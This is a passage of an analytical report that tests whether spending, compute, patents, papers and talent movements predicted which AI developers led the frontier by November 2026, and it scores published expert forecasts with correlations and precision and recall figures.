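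With ten firms, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.65 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, so −0.32 could easily be due to chance. The spending figures also cover phones, warehouses and everything else, so they measure what a company could have spent on AI rather than what it did spend. Amazon's figure includes part of the cost of running its web services. But the list leaves out the eventual leader, Anthropic, which didn't exist yet, and this omission favors the predictor.

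### Two ways to rank the spenders of 2026

Two reasonable measures of money lead to opposite answers for 2026. The first is capital spending, which is what a company pays for buildings and equipment. For the largest technology companies, that now means mostly data centers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected these companies' plans in late October. The second is the compute that each developer's own AI laboratory uses, whoever owns the machines, which Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025.

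| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Rank by compute used, end of 2025 | Index score, 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Not ranked | Not on the charts |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 2 | 61 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Not ranked | Not on the charts |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 3 or 4 | Outside the top three |
| OpenAI | About $0.2 billion at its recent rate | 1 | 62 |
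| Anthropic | Rents most of its compute | 3 or 4 | 65 |
| SpaceXAI | Not ranked | 5 | Outside the top three |

Across the six companies ranked by capital spending, with OpenAI and Anthropic tied for last, the correlation between that ranking and the November standings is −0.76. The correlation is negative because the newcomers rent their data centers, not because buying data centers makes a company's models worse. OpenAI's capital spending was only $46 million a quarter, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), although it had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute during the year. Much of what Amazon, Google and Microsoft build is used to train their competitors' models.

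Ranking by compute used gives a correlation of 0.50 across five developers, in the direction the theory predicts, but five firms ranked at random would do at least that well about 23% of the time. The compute ranking is also uncertain. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind was narrow, and Epoch AI's range for DeepMind ran from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips). Anthropic and Meta share third place in the calculation because their order is unclear.

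The same list does better at predicting who would be near the top. The five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 included all three frontier developers of November 2026, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 60%. Names drawn at random would have had an average precision of 19%. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already held the top three places on the index in January, so a persistence forecast would have named all three frontier developers and no others. Knowing who had the most compute therefore did not improve the forecast over those ten months.

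### A price of entry that keeps rising

All of these results fit a threshold account, in which a developer needs a certain amount of compute to compete for the frontier, but spending more beyond that doesn't decide who leads. If so, money is a much better predictor of which developers can't compete than of which one will lead.

Rich companies that didn't take the lead are the main evidence on whether cash predicts leadership, but some are better tests than others. Apple mostly chose not to spend. It returned far more cash to shareholders than it put into data centers, and in January 2026 it announced that its own models would be based on Google's Gemini. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, and until October 2025 its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing human-level AI independently. Amazon developed its own Nova models but put much of its effort into supplying and investing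 in Anthropic. These companies show that having cash isn't enough, but they don't show that spending it on their own research would have failed.

Meta is a cleaner case, because it spent the money and wanted to lead. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, it rebuilt its AI division, bought nearly half of Scale AI and hired researchers from its rivals. It planned to spend at least $135 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Its new Muse models led on one of the Intelligence Index's nine tests but were still outside the top three overall. Google's slump in the summer of 2026 is similar evidence over a shorter period, because it came in a year when the company planned to spend as much as $205 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

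DeepSeek is a test of the spending threshold because it had much less money than the American companies. It said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, and a month later its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model. The $5.6 million left out all of the earlier research and experiments, so it didn't show that money no longer mattered, as many people concluded. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips, which was still a fraction of the American companies' budgets. That was enough to follow the leaders closely, but so far no company with a small budget has taken the lead.

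SpaceXAI built one of the largest data centers in the world to train Grok, but this compute didn't produce a lead. In 2026 the company agreed to rent the whole site, and part of another, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

The threshold reading has two problems. Nobody can say in advance where the threshold is, and a forecaster who sets it afterwards, just below the poorest successful developer, will always be right. Anthropic's win is also weaker evidence that a poorer developer can win than it first appears, because the compute gap with OpenAI had narrowed a good deal by the time Anthropic took first place. Anthropic was well behind at the end of 2025, but its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, and was running at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Extra money may therefore still help above the threshold, with a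 delay of some months.

### How newcomers got the incumbents' computers

OpenAI and Anthropic used incumbents' money to get past a threshold in the billions that should have kept start-ups out. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, which went largely toward computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and announced a further investment, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023. Such alliances were normal by then. Vipra and Korinek listed five prominent independent AI companies in 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, and all five had at least one large technology company as an investor.

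Anthropic's backers arrived later but have invested more. Amazon put $8 billion into convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Amazon's stake was 14.6% and Google's was 13.4%.

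Gilbert and Newbery's model of preemption helps explain why companies would fund a rival. In the model, an incumbent outspends an entrant only if the two can't make a deal, and here they could. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to anyone, so backing a model developer brought them a large customer as well as a share of any success. For Google, it was also a hedge in case its own models fell behind, as they did for parts of 2026.

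The incumbents in these alliances have done well financially. Lichtenberg put Amazon's and Google's combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the machines. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces, where they keep a fee, brought in 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Incumbents would look much stronger in a forecast of who profits from AI than they do on the Intelligence Index.

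Amazon and Google have much less power over what Anthropic builds, because their shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the general voting power, while an independent trust chooses most of the board. Microsoft also lost some of its control over OpenAI. In October 2025 it ended up with about 27% of the company and a promise of $250 billion in Azure purchases, but gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's computing business first. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's main suppliers now include Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft. Having several suppliers makes a start-up harder for any one of them to control.

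The suppliers still have some leverage. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic warns investors that cloud providers may put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. It describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

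Renting compute at short notice is also expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company mainly blamed a $2 billion charge for matching donations and $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost much more than machines it had booked years ahead. A company with its own data centers avoids most of that premium, but its researchers can't necessarily use all the machines. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* points out that DeepMind can't draw on much of Google's compute because Google uses it elsewhere or rents it out, including to Anthropic.

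### The entrants' own money

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer needed a patron as they had in 2019 and 2023. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion. In November it sold another $81.3 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering ever, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That sale raised more than Amazon and Google together had invested in the company. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

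OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. Between February and July, it increased the compute spending it projected to investors from about $600 billion to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

The incumbents' cash advantage has shrunk. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies whose capital spending exceeds their operating cash have to draw on savings or borrow, and they raise money from some of the same investors as the start-ups.

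Access to capital markets matters more than the cash a company held when the race began. A company that leads also finds it easier to raise money, so it is hard to tell from 2026 data whether money causes leadership. OpenAI had little money of its own when it published GPT-3, and it received its largest investments after people had seen what its models could do. Anthropic also raised the most money after it had succeeded. Some of the correlation between compute and rank must come from investors backing developers that were already ahead.

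The newly wealthy entrants have also taken on risk. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and some run for decades. If its revenue stops growing, it will still owe this money, while Google or Microsoft could cover their commitments with revenue from search and software.

### Whether scale leaves one winner

If costs keep rising, the number of developers above the threshold could shrink to one. Vipra and Korinek made the fullest early case for this in 2023. Training a model is a large fixed cost, and they argued that serving one more customer costs very little. With fixed cost *F*, *q* customers and a cost *c* of serving each one,

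average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose that a developer spends $5 billion a year on research and $20 a year serving each customer. With 500 million customers, it spends $30 per customer, while a developer with 50 million spends $120. The larger firm can charge less and still afford a better next model. Vipra and Korinek added that one company can develop several models more cheaply than several companies can, and that chips and skilled staff are scarce. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two. In practice, they expected one or a few producers, with lively competition among weaker models.

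Three years later, a "small number" of producers still lead, and no single producer has emerged. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the main makers of frontier models in mid-2023, and the same three led in November 2026, four points apart. Several other independent companies faded, including Inflection AI, which lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Vipra and Korinek also correctly predicted plenty of competition below the top three.

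Serving customers turned out to be expensive, which is one reason the monopoly hasn't arrived. Models that reason at length, or work for hours as agents, use a lot of compute for each task. If serving a customer in the example costs $200 instead of $20, the larger developer spends $210 per customer and the smaller one $300. The smaller firm then spends 1.4 times as much per customer as its rival, down from four times, and it can survive that gap by being better at something. Demand has also grown so fast that several developers can each cover very large research budgets.

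Denain and Wu raise a more basic objection: the leader's fixed cost may not be much of a barrier. If most research spending goes on finding out what works, a follower can learn this from publications, rumors or a rival's outputs and pay for little more than the final run. A follower should then put a larger share of its compute into final runs than the leader does. MiniMax's share was 23% and OpenAI's was 10%, and Anthropic had accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share was only 12%, and MiniMax's also falls to about 12% if its video models are left out, so Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive.

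Cheap imitation could keep the market behind the frontier crowded for years without producing a new leader, because a follower still has to pay for its own exploration to get ahead. That leaves the frontier to the few developers that can afford it. Ownership of compute has also become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud companies held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025, with Google holding about a quarter of the total.

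## What a talent advantage predicts

A newcomer that rents compute still needs people who know how to use it, and in 2018 many of them worked for incumbents. Google's researchers were one of the main reasons to expect Google to lead. A forecaster could have measured a company's talent advantage by how many researchers it employed, how much they published or patented, or whether its few most important researchers stayed.

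Research headcount was a poor predictor of which company would lead. OpenAI had about 100 employees in March 2019, when Google had many times that number working on AI. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists only 31 authors. A forecaster who ranked companies by the size of their research staff would not have picked OpenAI, which led the field in 2023.

### Patents and papers as forecasts

In January 2019 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, ranked organizations by the number of AI inventions in their patent applications. IBM came first with 8,290 and Microsoft second with 5,930. The ranking was already two years out of date, because applications stay confidential for 18 months and the count stopped at the end of 2016. Mondaq's *WIPO Technology Trends 2019* gives more of the list.

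The same year, the investor Gleb Chuvpilo published a ranking based on the roughly 2,200 papers that two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, accepted in 2019. ActuIA's *AI Research Rankings 2019* (2019) reproduced it. The points in his ranking add up to about one per paper.

| Rank among companies | AI inventions, to the end of 2016 | Conference papers, 2019 (points) |
|---|---|---|
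| 1 | IBM, 8,290 | Google, 167.3 |
| 2 | Microsoft, 5,930 | Microsoft, 51.9 |
| 3 | Toshiba, 5,223 | Facebook, 33.1 |
| 4 | Samsung, 5,102 | IBM, 25.8 |
| 5 | NEC, 4,406 | Amazon, 14.3 |
| 6 | Fujitsu, 4,245 | Tencent, 8.8 |
| 7 | Hitachi, 4,180 | Alibaba, 7.5 |
| 8 | Panasonic, 4,175 | Bosch, 7.2 |
| 9 | Canon, 3,940 | Uber, 7.1 |
| 10 | Google (Alphabet), 3,800 | Intel, 6.9 |

Each list of ten companies includes only one of the three frontier developers of November 2026, Google, so as a forecast it has a precision of 10% and a recall of 33%. But the patent list ranked Google last, and none of its other nine companies was among the sixteen developers on Artificial Analysis's November charts. The paper list ranked Google first by a wide margin, and three more of its companies (Meta, Tencent and Alibaba) were on the charts.

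Patents were such a poor predictor partly because WIPO counted every AI invention since the 1950s. Deep learning, the technique behind language models, accounted for 2,399 applications in 2016, less than 1% of the nearly 340,000 inventions in the study. IBM's total therefore probably reflects decades of work on older methods and a habit of patenting heavily.

Ranking ten companies by their 2018 research budgets gives a rank correlation of −0.32 with the standings of November 2026, and ranking them by Chuvpilo's points for papers gives −0.03. Without OpenAI, the correlations for the nine incumbents are −0.04 for budgets and 0.37 for papers. Papers may therefore have been slightly better than budgets at sorting the incumbents, but a correlation among nine firms would have to exceed about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. OpenAI wasn't among Chuvpilo's top 20 companies, so the paper ranking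 didn't predict its standing.

OpenAI was easy to miss because it published its most important work of 2019, GPT-2, as a technical report that no conference list includes. Paper counts also give the transformer paper the same weight as one that nobody cites. Universities filled seven of the top ten places in Chuvpilo's full ranking, with Stanford second, but none of them became a frontier developer, and their graduates went to work for companies that did.

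Publishing was partly a way to hire. In a January 2016 email released in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes". He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. DeepMind became less open too, tightening its internal review of papers and holding back some on generative AI for six months, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025. Paper counts are therefore probably a worse guide now than in 2019, because the developers with the most valuable findings have the most reason to hide them.

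### Firms founded by the leader's former employees

A company keeps its data centers and cash when an employee resigns, but it can lose know-how. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), sought-after researchers take more than technical knowledge with them when they leave. They also have a sense of what is worth trying, they have managed very large training runs, and they can persuade colleagues to join them. Many of the leading American AI developers are in California, where courts generally don't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor.

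The best evidence on what happens next comes from cars and computer chips. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, Klepper (2009) traced the origins of 725 American car makers and 623 makers of integrated circuits. He called a firm a spinoff if a founder had worked for another firm in the same industry. By this report's definitions, most spinoffs are entrants, but they start with some of an established firm's skills.

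Fairchild Semiconductor is the most famous parent of spinoffs. Eight employees of the Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory left in 1957 to found it, with money from Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a military contractor that later made it a subsidiary. It was a backed entrant, much as OpenAI would be. Fairchild employees later left to start or rebuild other firms, and Klepper (2007) names National Semiconductor, AMD and Intel among the best-known spinoffs of Silicon Valley. Two Fairchild founders started Intel in 1968, and by 1992 it was the world's largest chip maker. National Semiconductor bought what was left of Fairchild in 1987.

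In the chip industry's first 30 years, nearly 100 firms entered in Silicon Valley. Almost all of them were spinoffs, and five were among the industry's top ten. Car makers clustered in a similar way around Detroit. None of the first 69 American car makers started in the Detroit area, but Olds Motor Works opened there in 1901 and produced more spinoffs than any other car maker. Three of those spinoffs became industry leaders. By 1910, seven of the ten largest car makers were in the Detroit area, with a combined 65% of the market.

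In both industries, Klepper found that better firms produced more spinoffs and that those spinoffs performed better. He attributed this to inheritance, meaning that founders took a good firm's methods with them. He gave less weight to another common explanation, that Detroit and Silicon Valley had unusually good suppliers and workers. But he noted that spinoffs were more frequent in those two places, so local conditions may have played some part. Good firms may also have hired people who would have done well anywhere. A founder's previous employer is a useful clue for a forecaster whether the founder learned from the firm or was already talented.

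A talent advantage is a better clue to which group to watch than to which firm will win. Even in the most favorable place in the industry, only five of nearly 100 entrants became leaders, or about 5%. The Computer History Museum notes that many companies descended from Fairchild failed because of weak products, bad timing or poor management.

Hiring a rival's employees one at a time seems to transfer less knowledge. Ganco (2013) found that complex knowledge spreads poorly to established rivals this way but can still reach start-ups founded by former employees. A plausible reason is that complex work depends on several people who know different parts of it, and founders often leave together.

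### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

The eight researchers who wrote Google's 2017 transformer paper had all left the company by August 2023. Between them they co-founded at least seven start-ups, including Cohere, Character.AI, Essential AI and Sakana AI. None became a frontier developer, and in June 2026 Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI. Google still took the lead in November 2025. Inventing the transformer had given the eight a good reputation with investors, but the design was public, so competitors could use it without hiring them.

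OpenAI got more from Google by hiring people who could decide what to try next. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI, and Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper, joined in 2021.

Anthropic is the closest parallel to Intel. A group of OpenAI employees left to found it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had been vice president of research, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Two other founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had measured how error falls with training compute. That finding was already public, but the founders had also planned and run the largest language-model project of the time together, which fits Ganco's result well.

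Other OpenAI veterans have done less well so far. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and lost its chief executive to Meta a year later. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that a fourth co-founder had left within a year, this one to rejoin OpenAI. The success rate among the three best-known offshoots, one in three, is much higher than Silicon Valley's one in twenty only because it leaves out the offshoots few people remember.

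### Meta's hiring drive

Meta tried to acquire talent quickly by hiring people from many competitors. In the summer of 2025 it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Mark Zuckerberg made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Altman said that some of his staff had turned down signing bonuses of $100 million. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

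Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Meta was still recruiting a year later. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz had joined Meta in August 2026, after returning to OpenAI from Thinking Machines earlier that year.

Meta's models improved on the disappointing Llama 4, and one outranked Google's best in September 2026, but Meta was outside the top three in November. The hiring drive therefore seems to have helped Meta return to the group just behind the leaders, but Meta spent heavily on data centers too, so it is impossible to say how much the new researchers contributed. Seventeen months may also be too short to judge a new team.

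### Who stays and who arrives

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of each developer's hires who were still there after two years. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The first column of figures below comes from SignalFire and the next two from Zeki.

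| Developer | Hires still there after two years | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Index score, 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% | 65 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 61 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not given | Outside the top three |

SignalFire's ranking came out in May 2025, when most comparisons put OpenAI or Google first. Anyone who used it to predict the leader in November 2026 would have correctly picked Anthropic. SignalFire also found that eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1.

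Both retention and arrivals per departure have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the November standings, but a random ordering of four firms would match or exceed that one time in six. SignalFire's figures also cover all employees, and Meta's cover the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI staff separately. Anthropic's retention rate is not extraordinary by outside standards. SignalFire (2026) put the yearly departure rate of engineers at large technology companies at about 9%, which would leave 83% after two years. The comparison is rough because new hires tend to leave sooner than established staff.

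Arrivals per departure is a worse measure than it looks, because it depends heavily on growth. If a company's staff grows by a share *g* in a year and a share *d* of its staff leaves,

arrivals ÷ departures = 1 + *g*/*d*

If 10% of the staff left both Anthropic and DeepMind every year, Anthropic, growing at 152%, would have about 16 arrivals per departure, and DeepMind, growing at 27%, would have fewer than 4. Different growth rates could therefore explain most of the gap between them, even if staff were equally happy at both companies.

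Applied in reverse to Zeki's figures, the formula implies that about 7% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers left in a year, compared with about 21% at OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the growth rates appear to be averages over several years, but they suggest that Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI isn't only due to growth.

DeepMind probably gained specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, although Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in these fields. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. Because two people joined for every one who left, about 31 specialists would have arrived for every 19 who left. DeepMind's mix of skills still shifted away from language models. It may also have lost better specialists than it gained, since these counts don't measure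 quality.

### Whether departures come before a fall or after it

On June 18, 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, announced he was leaving Google for OpenAI. Within days, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*). Two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed Jumper. In August, Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left to found a start-up on the day Google reorganized its AI division.

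Google had already slipped when Shazeer and Jumper left in June, though investors seem to have read their departures as a warning. Kahn noted that by then Google's best models often ranked outside the top five and that it was releasing new ones more slowly than Anthropic. Google regained first place in early November without either of them. This doesn't show that losing them was harmless, because Shazeer may already have done much of his work on Gemini 4 when he left. Any damage would be more likely to show in the models of 2027.

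Shazeer's first departure looks different. He left in 2021, frustrated that Google wouldn't release the chatbot he had helped build, more than a year before ChatGPT embarrassed the company. Google brought him back in 2024 through a licensing deal with Character.AI reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and he stayed for less than two years. The caution that drove him out the first time probably also delayed Google's chatbot. If so, his leaving was an early symptom of the delay and may not have caused much of it. A forecaster could still have used it as a warning sign, since it came before the delay hurt Google.

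Meta's recruiting raid in the summer of 2025 is the nearest thing to an experiment on losing talent, because Meta chose researchers for their skills, not because their employers were in trouble. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both lost researchers, but Google took the lead that November and OpenAI held first place in January 2026. Losing many people at once had no visible effect on either company's position within half a year.

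More regular data could separate the explanations. Let *G* be the number of index points by which a developer trails the leader in a given quarter, and *E* the share of its researchers who leave. Someone with several years of figures for every large developer could estimate two equations:

*G*(now) = *a* + *b* × *G*(last quarter) + *c* × *E*(last quarter)

*E*(now) = *k* + *m* × *E*(last quarter) + *n* × *G*(last quarter)

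If departures come before a developer falls behind, *c* should be clearly above zero, meaning that a developer that loses more people falls further behind than its earlier position would suggest. If departures come afterward, *n* should be above zero. Both could be true, with departures and falling behind each making the other worse. Effects might take a year or more to appear, so the equations would also need longer delays, but five developers over three years provide only about 60 observations.

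Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People who were only following the winners would have had little reason to choose Meta, so pay must explain some of the movement. Anthropic and OpenAI could also offer shares that were not yet publicly traded, but Anthropic lost that advantage when it went public in November 2026. If researchers keep moving there at the same rate while it leads, they are probably following its success. If fewer move there while it still leads, much of its hiring advantage was financial.

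## How experts' forecasts of AI leadership turned out

Between 2017 and 2023, people who forecast the AI race mostly reasoned from data, money, computers or talent, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. Twelve of the best-known forecasts came from journalists, executives, engineers, analysts, an investor and a futurist. Few gave a probability, and most gave no date. The test for undated forecasts is the state of the field in November 2026, when the frontier developers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

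The twelve forecasts aren't a fair sample of expert opinion, because forecasts often become famous for being very wrong, so their failure rate doesn't show how often experts fail. The forecasters' reasons are more useful, since they show which resource each one trusted.

### Lists of giants

In December 2017, The Economist's *Google leads in the race to dominate artificial intelligence* described a contest among the world's technology giants, and named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft as the largest Western ones. Companies had completed about $21.3 billion of AI-related mergers and acquisitions that year, 26 times as much as in 2015. The headline described the present, but it did reasonably well as a forecast. Google was a frontier developer on November 18, 2026, although it was third.

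An editorial in the same issue argued that AI looked tailor-made for the giants because they had so much data and computing power. Garcìa Veiga (2018), in *Coding competition*, gives a detailed summary in Spanish. The Economist put seven companies at the center of the contest (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft, Alibaba and Baidu) and made their advantage depend on three questions:

- Would AI go on needing huge amounts of real-world data? Developers might use simulated data instead, as DeepMind had done with a Go program that knew only the rules and surpassed its predecessor after three days of playing itself.
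- How much of the data for particular uses, such as health care, would the giants come to control?
- Would researchers keep publishing what they learned?

The Economist mainly claimed that the giants were well placed to lead in AI, but two of the three eventual leaders weren't giants. It did identify the conditions under which its forecast would fail. AI went on needing real-world data, but the data turned out to be public text, which newcomers could collect too. Researchers also kept publishing for long enough that OpenAI could build on Google's transformer.

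In September 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, published *AI Superpowers*. According to McAfee's *Review of AI Superpowers*, Lee argued that success came mostly from data because everyone had access to the same algorithms. He thought seven companies dominated AI: Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Six months later the futurist Amy Webb (2019) added IBM and Apple in *The Big Nine*. She chose these nine because they had the most control over cloud computing, research, data and the software tools developers used (VentureBeat, 2019).

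Google is the only company on any of these lists that was among the three leaders in November 2026. The lists look more accurate if the frontier is defined more broadly. In September 2026, on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta behind only Anthropic and OpenAI, and the strongest open-weight models came from Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. With Google and SpaceXAI, that makes nine developers. This definition is generous, since DeepSeek's best model scored 36 when the leaders scored 53.

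| List | Precision, top three | Recall, top three | Precision, wider frontier | Recall, wider frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist's seven, 2017 | 14% | 33% | 43% | 33% |
| Lee's seven, 2018 | 14% | 33% | 43% | 33% |
| Webb's nine, 2019 | 11% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Seven names drawn at random | 14% | 33% | 43% | 33% |

Precision triples because Meta and Alibaba now count as hits. Recall stays the same because each list names three of nine frontier developers instead of one of three. The random draw in the last row is from the sixteen developers on Artificial Analysis's November charts plus five giants missing from those charts, such as Microsoft and Amazon. It improves by exactly as much as Lee's list, so the improvement comes from an easier test. Counting Tencent as a tenth frontier developer would raise Lee's list to 57% precision and 40% recall, slightly better than chance.

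The random draw is a harsh standard, though, because it uses a list of companies from 2026, and five of the nine developers on it did not exist when Lee's book came out. Z.ai was founded in 2019, Anthropic in 2021, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI in 2023. Of the four that did exist, Lee named three (Google, Facebook and Alibaba) and missed only OpenAI. Someone picking at random from the hundreds of companies then working on AI would almost never have done so well.

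Neither Lee nor Webb was trying to predict who would build the best model. Lee wrote mainly about the use of AI, and thought that in the era he was describing, competent engineers with plenty of data would matter more than brilliant researchers. Webb wrote scenarios for the next 50 years and argued that her nine companies would shape AI's future. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, went on to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with money and computers, which surely counts as shaping AI's future. But her claim was so broad that it's hard to see how it could have been wrong.

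### Whether OpenAI could compete with Google

Elon Musk, a co-founder and funder of OpenAI, forecast in a January 2018 email that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google." The email comes from a selection that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself against his lawsuit. Musk was responding to a chart from Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities between 20 and 30 each. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, answered that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers.

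In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600 and hoped to get to 5,000. OpenAI proposed to raise the money for them as a for-profit company, but the founders couldn't agree on who would control it. Musk wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla because he thought that was the only way to raise enough. He left the board in February 2018.

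On December 26 he emailed again. He put the chance of OpenAI being relevant to Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources" at 0%, and added, "Not 1%." In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money in return for a capped profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. That was a dramatic change in resources by any reasonable reading, so the forecast shouldn't be scored because its condition wasn't met. Ignoring the condition would give it a Brier score of 1.

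Musk did make a claim in the same email that can be scored. He wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." Many others agreed that OpenAI needed far more money. In October 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called Microsoft's billion "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need. Yet OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 without billions a year, and the computing for its final training run cost about $4 million. Musk was right that the race would cost billions a year, but wrong that OpenAI needed that much immediately.

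Sam Altman made a similar conditional forecast in October 2020, four months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. According to Internal Tech Emails, he wrote that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars." OpenAI got the money, but a rough calculation suggests that it overtook DeepMind with less than he expected. GPT-4's final run cost about $78 million, and OpenAI's final runs in 2024 used about a tenth of its research compute. If the share was the same in 2022, GPT-4 needed somewhat less than $1 billion of research compute in total. OpenAI then needed many billions to stay at the front, so Altman was right that it would need that much money, but he expected the need a few years too early.

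The best reasoning in these emails is Sutskever's. In June 2017 he explained that Google's extra computers had until recently let it run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university laboratory could still compete. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and he wrote that the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. He was early to describe the rising cost of entry that later pushed out most start-ups. But he was far too optimistic about the total. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI (AI that matches people at most work), but OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone.

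Brockman's reply to Musk in January 2018 also contains a forecast that held up. After talking to possible backers, he reported little trouble interesting them in AGI and a "very large appetite for investments." Microsoft invested in OpenAI within eighteen months. But he planned for 300 employees by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020, and in March 2019 OpenAI still had about 100.

### Open models, small teams and Google's chips

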